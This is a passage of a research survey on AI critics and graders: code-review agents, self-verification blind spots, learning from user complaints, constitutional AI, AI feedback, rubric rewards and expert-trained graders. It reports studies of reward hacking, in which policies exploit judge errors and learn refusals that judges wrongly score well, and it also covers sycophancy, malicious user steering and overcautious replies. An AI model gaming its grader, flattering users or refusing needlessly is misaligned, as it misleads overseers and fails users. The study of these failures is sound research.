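Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) report less favorable figures for AI in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, an academic study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by AI agents. But the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. They didn't use the agents' other 73,000 or so suggestions.

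Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the unused suggestions and found that 28.7% were incorrect, while in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem in another way. The gap between agents and human reviewers narrows if any related change to the code counts. Agents' comments on human-written code led directly to a change in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 47.6% for human reviewers. The agents' rate is still far below the 53% that OpenAI reported, perhaps because the study covers many tools and defines a change differently. The data also end in November 2025, so they are weak evidence about the newest AI reviewers.

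### Testing reviewers on known bugs

A test with known bugs can measure recall, the share of bugs a reviewer finds, which acceptance rates can't. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 174 pull requests that each introduced a bug developers later had to fix. The best of nine AI reviewers, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful.

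These results don't show that people would have done better. All the bugs had got past whatever checks the project made before accepting the change, so any original human reviewers had missed them. In CriticGPT's test on natural errors, by contrast, people had already caught every error.

More recent models do better in some cases but still miss many errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches, small code changes meant to fix a reported problem. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The models could run code, and a setting controlled how much work they did.

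| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for Opus. They also raised few false alarms, since 205 of the 232 rejections across all models and settings (88%) were of wrong patches.

A reviewer's precision depends on the share of patches that are wrong, so its precision in a test can be a poor guide to its precision in use. In the sample, 61% of patches were wrong, but stricter tests reject only about one in six of all the passing patches for the same software. At that rate, the same reviewers would have a precision of about 49%, meaning that about half of their rejections would be false alarms.

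The labels are also open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check something the original request didn't require, so some acceptances may have been reasonable. Two of the paper's three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, although the results do little to promote it.

### Real bugs that nobody fixes

Tests that score critics against a list of known bugs have a further weakness, because a critic may find real bugs that aren't on the list. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to search 20 codebases as they stood at the start of 2025, then compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any run's findings matched one of them.

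By that standard, more than nine in ten findings were false alarms. But a panel of four of the same ten models tried to demonstrate a sample of the reported bugs by running the code, and confirmed about 85% of the findings it could settle. People checked some of these findings themselves and agreed with 93% of the panel's verdicts. Most of the supposed false alarms were therefore real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed.

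Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of these real bugs unfixed for at least ten years. Some may be too minor to bother with, in which case even correct reports waste developers' time. Others may be serious bugs that nobody has noticed, and the study can't separate these from the minor ones.

The models and the maintainers tended to find different problems. The models more often reported local mistakes such as faulty arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle inputs it was supposed to support. Different runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, even within the same type of bug. Running the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for human review.

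## What do users notice that automatic critics miss?

Some faults in an answer depend on who asked, unlike a bug in a program, which any reviewer can find. Suppose four people receive the corrected dishwasher plan. One replies that they meant the washing machine, another that their dispenser is broken, and a third that they only wanted one sentence. The fourth reports an hour later that the dishes are still dirty. Without these replies, a critic that sees only the question and the plan has to guess the users' intent, circumstances and taste, and whether the advice worked.

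A critic that can ask questions or read a user's earlier conversations has less to guess. Many complaints also require no private knowledge. For example, a critic could have noticed, just as a user could, that the three-step plan leaves the dispenser shut. So when a user catches something the critic missed, the critic may have lacked the information or may have overlooked a fault it had enough information to find.

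### Why critics overlook the task model's errors

A critic with the same training and inputs as the task model tends to share its blind spots, which is one reason self-correction often fails. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this with six models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers when checking them. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. A judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own answers, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it reached the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

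More capable models are not necessarily better at catching their own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own model family. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) similarly reports that some of the best critics of reasoning about audio were worse at critiquing their own reasoning than other models'.

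Lu and colleagues measure a critic's value as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and the critic accepts all of those. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 88% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 28 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 8 points. In their experiments, the gain was largest when the critic came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers.

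Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys or tempting options. But the more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even across companies. Because a judge marks an error it shares as correct, judges in the study overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

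Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with a cheaper, faster kind of automatic judge and found that both kinds tended to make the same errors.

### Giving the critic something new to go on

A second model still helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 documents and programs, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A lightweight outside model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

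Tools can supply facts that neither model knows. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges web search and a way to run code. On hard programming problems, one judge picked the working solution over a failing one 72% of the time with tools and 38% without them, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all the failing solutions and most of the judges were GPT models, so they may have favoured a familiar style.

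On long factual answers, search raised the score of a judge with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%, but that of a judge with more detailed instructions only from 78% to 80%. Results in mathematics were mixed. Tools therefore help most where the judge has no reliable basis for its verdict and a program or web page could provide one.

Outside information helps critics, especially the correct answer. In *HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge with the correct answer criticised a model's failed searches, and the model trained on these critiques. Most of the benefit disappeared when the judge didn't have the answer.

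Asking a critic a narrower question can also help it catch wrong answers, even without new information. Jin and colleagues had a model identify a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then describe that detail in the image without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the proposed answer.

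None of these methods would tell a critic that the user meant the washing machine.

### Revising with and without a user's complaint

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether users' complaints help a model fix faults that it wouldn't fix by itself. They started with planted errors so that they knew what was wrong. They had Gemini 3 Flash damage the answer to each of 500 hard questions in four separate ways, which produced 2,000 faulty answers.

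| Planted error | Original | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | High inflation made the central bank raise interest rates | Raising interest rates caused the high inflation |
| Missing detail | A database command deletes inactive users | The command deletes all users |
| Swapped name | Use the pandas library for a table of data | Use the numpy library |
| Reversed logic | Install only if the user is an administrator | Install only if the user is not an administrator |

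Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, with instructions for fixing it. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, then each revised every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without.

For the second part of the study, the researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They kept only the 47.9% that Gemini classified as improving the answer for anyone asking the same question. This excluded cases like a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan.

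| Share of faults fixed | Large model, no complaint | Large model, with complaint | Small model, no complaint | Small model, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, but its results for the four types of error average to the figures in the table.)

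The large model fixed most of the faults without the user's complaint, and needed it in only about one real case in five. This share would probably be higher without the filter, which removed the complaints that depended most on private knowledge. A model has little chance of guessing that a cook is vegan, though it can sometimes guess that a recipe is missing an ingredient.

Less specific complaints helped less. In a smaller test on planted errors, the small model's success rate rose by about 10 points when it was told only that something was wrong, by 17 when the complaint identified the problem, and by 32 when the complaint also explained the fix. For the large model, the gains were about 3, 6 and 9 points. A good part of the benefit in the main experiment therefore came from the solutions in the complaints, which real users often can't provide.

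### When the judge prefers the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revisions was better without seeing the complaint. For real conversations, it picked the large model's revision *without* feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one with feedback in 32.5%. The rest were ties.

That verdict could be fair if both revisions had fixed the fault and one was better written. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not.

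| Source of the fault | Model that revised the answer | Number of cases | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Large | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Small | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaint | Large | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaint | Small | 274 | 54.0% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that models struggle to judge what they can't fix. When they used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only after reading the complaint. They speculate that user feedback contains information the models never learned.

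Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, at least for planted errors. When a judge compared each damaged answer with the original, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. The error stood out because it was the only difference between the two texts. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, and style changes made up a larger share of the edits in revisions written without feedback. The judge may have been able to recognise the error but given more weight to style. If so, a critic might do better if someone pointed it to the right sentence, even without teaching it anything new.

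The results for real complaints are also much less certain than those for planted errors. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the fault, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions against people's. Agreement was strong for planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but weak for real complaints, at 0.24 (chance agreement would give 0). The 34% and 54% depend on these decisions. If a revision labelled as the only corrected one had not solved the problem, the judge may have been right to reject it.

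The test with real complaints measured whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a revision written in response to it, whether or not the answer improved overall. The researchers didn't have people compare the revisions in the main study because, in a small trial, people found the long texts too hard to compare. So the study gives good evidence that complaints help models fix specific errors, and weaker evidence that judges undervalue real users' feedback.

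### The case that user feedback is too noisy

The study was partly a reply to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which had found much less benefit. Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn complaints in real conversations and used GPT-4o mini to write two replacements for each, one from the original question alone and one from the question, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model rated the version based on the complaint higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

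The 19% is unsurprising, since a judge that sees only a request for pasta has no reason to favour a vegan recipe. The 48% is harder to explain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would attribute it to biased judging, but seeing the old answer may also have led GPT-4o mini to write a worse replacement. The old answer often came from a much weaker model, and GPT-4o mini may have stuck too closely to it, as the model in the SDPO experiments did when it saw its original answer. The replacement based on the question alone did not have this disadvantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this difference by showing the old answer in both conditions.

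Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. The table shows their results with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | WildBench, Vicuna 7B | WildBench, Mistral 7B |
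|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Replacements based on the question | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replacements based on the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved performance on the short questions but reduced it on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely. For example, a model that learned from many complaints to add detail might do so even when the user asked for a short answer.

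The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A complaint can be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to and still teach a model little about answering other people. Some of the noise also comes from using software to detect complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and in their check against human labels, only about 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback. It also missed nearly two-thirds of the real feedback.

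### Training on users' conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat by whether they gave feedback. Users retried a request and gave some feedback in 26.5% of all messages, and in 83% of those after the fifth turn of a conversation.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B on this feedback. The model rewrote its answer using the user's next message, and training made the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The researchers also added a summary of each user's preferences, based on past conversations, to the training examples. To test the result, they had OpenAI's o3 compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and estimate which the user would prefer.

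The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites that ignored the old answer and the user's reply raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites that used both raised it to 52.0%. So about 70% of the improvement came without the users' comments. On two standard benchmarks, the comments added only about a point. Ten people preferred the model trained with the comments to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but the reported results don't include a human comparison with the version that ignored them.

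The users had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. Some complaints would therefore have been about faults that the new answers didn't have, so the experiment may understate what a developer could learn from replies to its own model.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses SDPO with the user's next message as the feedback. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, and the model replies with "yes" and a full sentence. The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The model learns to avoid the extra words by re-evaluating its answer with this objection in context. If the next message is about something else, the model learns almost nothing from it.

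After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3 8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five benchmarks. With randomly chosen conversations, it gained 1.4 points on a general helpfulness test but lost 0.6 on hard maths and coding questions. The smaller Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on the helpfulness test and lost 1.2 on the hard questions. Training it to imitate the answers in the same conversations roughly halved its helpfulness score, so the improvement didn't come from copying them.

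The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. However, the same language model played the user and judged the results. Real users are less consistent and don't answer every message with a useful comment.

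### Flattery, manipulation and unrepresentative users

A user's approval is a poor guide when the user is mistaken or wants something harmful. Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise models for answering requests the models should have refused. Training on praise would encourage more such answers. It could also encourage flattery, because someone with a bad business plan may thank a model for admiring it and argue with one that points out the flaws. Something similar may explain why OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in side-by-side trials.

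Some users may also try to change the model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that repeated feedback could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method can't distinguish honest complaints from malicious ones. Fast adaptation makes this more worrying. If 50 messages are enough to teach a model one person's taste in summaries, a similar number might teach it to agree with that person's false beliefs. Limiting the change to that user's copy of the model would protect other people but not the user.

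Developers can filter the feedback before training on it. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, training raised the win rate by about 23 points when a reward model discarded poor examples, and by only 2.5 points without the filter. But such a filter can also discard useful corrections because it underrates them, which is the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported in their judge. Automatic judgment can also enter the data when a model converts users' replies into ratings, as in the method that *WildReward* (2026) describes. If a reply is unclear, the model can rate the answer itself, so a rating that appears to come from the user may come from the model.

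The users in these datasets are not a random sample of the public either. People in WildChat got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Liu and colleagues' other source, LMSYS, came from a site where people test and compare chatbots. Variety among users matters, since Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount from ten. But adding more users doesn't settle whose preferences a model should follow. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners. A single model trained on everyone's complaints could come to favour the preferences of the majority, or of whoever complains most.

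People who give up on a bad answer and leave are missing from the feedback. Most people who acted on the advice are missing too, because the conversations show whether the advice worked only if the user came back and said so.

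## How much human feedback is needed once a model does most of the grading?

A person can write down a standard once and have a model apply it to every answer in a training run. People can also critique a few thousand answers and train a model to imitate their judgment on the rest. Both methods save most of the hours people would spend grading every answer. But the policy then learns from a grader (a reward model or judge that supplies the rewards), which can misapply what people told it.

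### Sixteen principles instead of labels

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. People wrote 16 short principles, which the paper calls a constitution, and a few worked examples. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The training had five steps:

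1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to draw out something harmful, such as how to steal from a grocery store.
2. The model critiques its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, then revises it. It does this four times.
3. Developers fine-tune a fresh model on the revisions.
4. That model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
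5. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

Step 4 produced 182,831 comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, and at that rate people would have needed about 3,100 hours to make the same number of comparisons. But the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels.

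Crowdworkers preferred the new model to one trained on human labels of harm, but this may reflect a change in instructions as well as the quality of the labels. Anthropic had asked its earlier labellers to pick the more harmless answer, which probably led them to favour evasive replies like "I can't answer that". In the new test, it told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained why the model objected, so the older labels reflected a standard that Anthropic had since dropped. An advantage of written principles is that a developer who changes the standard can have the model redo all the labels.

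The critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made almost no difference for the largest models. Many critiques were wrong or overstated. In the grocery example, the fourth critique objected that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that a child had asked. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it makes the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

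With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but a person first had to read the replies to notice the problem.

### From a list to a long document

Anthropic has used versions of this method on its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of standalone principles with a new constitution that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic argues that a model needs to know the reasons to handle situations that no rule covers, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The new constitution is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

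Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to write example conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. In experiments mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic found that three kinds of training each reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training tasks: training on documents about the constitution, on good answers to difficult questions, and on varied reinforcement learning tasks. The company warns that Claude's behaviour may still depart from the constitution.

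### Do AI preferences match human ones?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human preferences and another on preferences from a larger language model. Human evaluators then compared the policies.

| Measure | AI preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
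| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators chose the policy trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, which is a tie. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also trained a policy directly on a small model's scores, from 1 to 10, for every answer. People preferred this policy 60% of the time to one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's preferences. Direct scoring avoids a problem with reward models, which become less accurate as the policy changes because they learned from its old answers.

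Equal averages can hide many disagreements about individual answers. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model agreed with the majority of human judges on only 71.4% of pairs. Summaries and everyday conversations are also easy to judge. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder judgment by asking scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. No model prompted to judge the hypotheses gave ratings that correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. The models rated almost everything as fairly good and rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own.

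A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' preferences outperformed the judges by up to 27%. Its predictions also matched the scientists better than reviewers matched each other. The 5,259 scientists whose ratings were usable spent about 15 minutes each, or about 1,300 hours in total. The judges were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better without training on such preferences.

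Human labels can also correct the bias in a much larger set of AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that this works better than mixing the two kinds of label. In a mixture, the more numerous AI labels outweigh the human ones wherever the two consistently disagree. This may be why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from adding AI labels to human ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined careful human annotation with automatic curation to assemble 26 million preference pairs, far more than people could have checked one by one.

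### Rubrics

A constitution's principles apply to all answers, whereas a rubric usually lists criteria for answers to one question. Lambert describes rubrics as a recent extension of AI feedback to tasks without checkable answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics also help when answers are checkable, because they can reward sound reasoning as well as a correct result.

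In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes criteria and marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a judge checks every answer against the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the checks into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

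Here $g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is true of the answer and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a rubric for the dishwasher plan has weights of 3 for opening the dispenser before adding soap, 1 for naming the soap and −1 for including unrelated steps. The faulty three-step plan names the soap and has no unrelated steps, so it scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The corrected plan scores 5 out of 5, or 1.

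A rubric is a bit like a critique written in advance. Anyone can read it and see what earns a reward, but it can't cover faults its author didn't foresee.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, they unanimously rejected 39% of these decisions on medical questions early in training and 65% later. The trained model was increasingly rewarded because of the judge's mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

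A better judge could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. The frontier models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the policy after its medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

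About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or being correct. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. But only models made these comparisons, and people might have valued the extra detail more.

Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so a fixed template is less likely to earn full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

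### Learning to grade like an expert

Experts can't always put everything they look for into a rubric. Ye and Benton had an expert critique a sample of answers instead, and trained a weaker model to grade the rest. Their method is a loop:

1. The expert writes a critique and a score from 0 to 100 for some of the current policy's answers.
2. The grader learns to imitate the expert, either from a prompt based on the critiques or through fine-tuning.
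3. GRPO trains the policy on the grader's scores.
4. Training pauses while the expert critiques new answers and the developers update the grader.

With a prompted grader, the expert scored 100 answers every 50 training steps, and training paused when the scores clearly fell. Fine-tuned graders were more robust, so the researchers just updated them every 250 to 800 steps.

In one experiment, Qwen3 8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for AI alignment research proposals, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. In both, the grader was based on the same model as the policy.

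Ye and Benton measure success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with expert grading throughout} - \text{starting score}}$$

Having experts do all the grading raised the stories' scores by 39 points and the plans' by 18. A method that raised the stories' scores by 31 points would achieve about 80% of the stories' gain from full expert grading.

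The table converts the expert's work into hours, at ten minutes per answer. For stories, the expert did about 3,000 gradings, 50 times fewer than when the expert did all the grading, which implies about 150,000 in that case. For plans, the table assumes 100,000. The other counts follow from the reported ratios.

| Task | Source of the rewards | Gap recovered | Expert gradings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
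| Stories | Grader with a plain prompt | 8% | Progress checks only | – |
| Stories | Grader with rubrics based on critiques | up to 35% | 3,000 | 500 |
| Stories | Fine-tuned grader, fewer critiques | about 80% | 7,500 | 1,250 |
| Stories | Fine-tuned grader, more critiques | 100% | 50,000 | 8,300 |
| Stories | Expert | 100% (by definition) | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Plans | Grader with a plain prompt | 39% | Progress checks only | – |
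| Plans | Grader with rubrics based on critiques | about 35% | 3,300 | 560 |
| Plans | Fine-tuned grader | 100% | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| Plans | Expert | 100% (by definition) | 100,000 | 16,700 |

Rubrics helped with stories, but almost all the improvement came before the second update. With plans, they did no better than a plain prompt. Each rubric drew on only ten graded examples. The expert did most of the grading to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation.

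Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch of critiques. With a small number, it made the story grader agree less with the expert than before. It took between 1,000 and 10,000 critiques to get past this stage, so a few dozen careful ones would not have been enough.

The later batches mattered too. When Ye and Benton restarted the policy's training from the beginning, graders that had learned from two or three batches recovered the whole gap, but a grader that had seen only the original model's answers did not.

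At ten minutes each, 7,500 critiques would take one person about seven months. Each update in that run needed 1,500 new critiques, which ten people could write in just over three working days with training paused. A developer could manage that for stories. But if each review took 109 minutes, as in GDPval, 7,500 reviews would take one person 13,600 hours, or six and a half working years.

People might also need to write more critiques than Claude did, because a person's standards may shift from day to day and several reviewers will disagree. Claude Opus 4.1 was inconsistent too (its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points), but another model's reasoning may be easier for a small model to imitate than a person's. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The 100% mark is also somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers stopped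 expert-graded training when the policy's answers became too uniform.

### Critiques or scores for the grader

Ye and Benton also tested whether the grader needs the expert's written critiques. They trained another story grader on as many gradings as in the largest run (20,000 at first and 10,000 per update), but gave it only the scores. The policy over-optimised this grader within 200 steps of every update. It over-optimised the grader trained on full critiques far less, with 800 steps between updates.

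In a further test, the researchers left out the expert's scores instead. They showed the grader the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. The grader recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when it learned from both critiques and scores. So the expert may not need to give scores, because the grader can supply the ones the policy trains on.

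In an earlier and different use of critiques, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model critique both answers in each human comparison and gave the critiques to the reward model as input for scoring. Training on 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo critiques gave better accuracy than training on 200,000 without critiques. This is the basis for the claim that one good critique is worth about 40 comparisons.

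That rate depends on having a strong critic and a weak reward model. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 comparisons were as useful as about 90,000 without them, and the benefit mostly disappeared once 200,000 comparisons were available. Critiques from a small Llama model made one reward model less accurate, and critiques helped little when the reward model already had extensive preference training.

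GPT-4 Turbo may also have contributed its own knowledge of the right answers. To isolate this effect, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score answers directly, but this baseline was right on only 7% of reasoning questions, where guessing would give 50%. Ties probably counted as errors. The study didn't train a policy, so it couldn't show whether critiques make over-optimisation less likely.

Ye and Benton's experiment did show this, but the grader trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the other produced a number directly. It is therefore unclear whether the expert's words helped or just the chance to reason.

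Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to answering this question in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained with judges that gave only a score soon over-optimised those judges. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first were rated highly by the strong judge, but only if the small judges had learned from its written reasoning. Training reasoning judges only to match its scores was not enough, and neither was giving its rubrics to judges that didn't reason.

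But the high ratings were misleading, because the policies had learned to decline requests in a way that the strong judge wrongly scored as good. GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, made the same error, and a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash there in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The small judges had evidently learned the strong judge's weaknesses along with its standards. A person who read a handful of the refusals would probably have spotted the problem immediately. Ye and Benton's results carry a similar risk, because the model that wrote the expert critiques also measured the final performance.

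### What people still have to do

Somebody has to decide what the grader should reward. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles informally and thought a wider group should develop the principles for real use. Standards also need revision during training, when the policy develops faults that the people who wrote them didn't think to forbid.

People also have to read some answers without relying on the grader's opinion. Ye and Benton's progress checks used 100 answers, which would take a person about 17 hours. If 5% of answers had a fault that the grader missed, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including one. If only 0.5% had it, the chance would be 39%, and people would have to read about 1,000 answers to be as sure. A small sample will therefore catch a common fault such as needless refusals but may well miss a rare and dangerous error.

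Detecting when a grader has drifted from the expert's judgment is harder. The grader's own scores don't help, since they keep rising during over-optimisation. Ye and Benton tracked the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores, but a precise estimate took around 1,000 expert gradings, or about 170 hours. Even then, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive.

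Automatic warnings can save some of this time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how policies exploit them, and tests an automatic detector on the results. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the frontier models' scores peaked, although the weak judge's scores were still rising.

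A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training or collect new feedback, since it can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria. But it can't show that the criteria are wrong. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the frontier models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.
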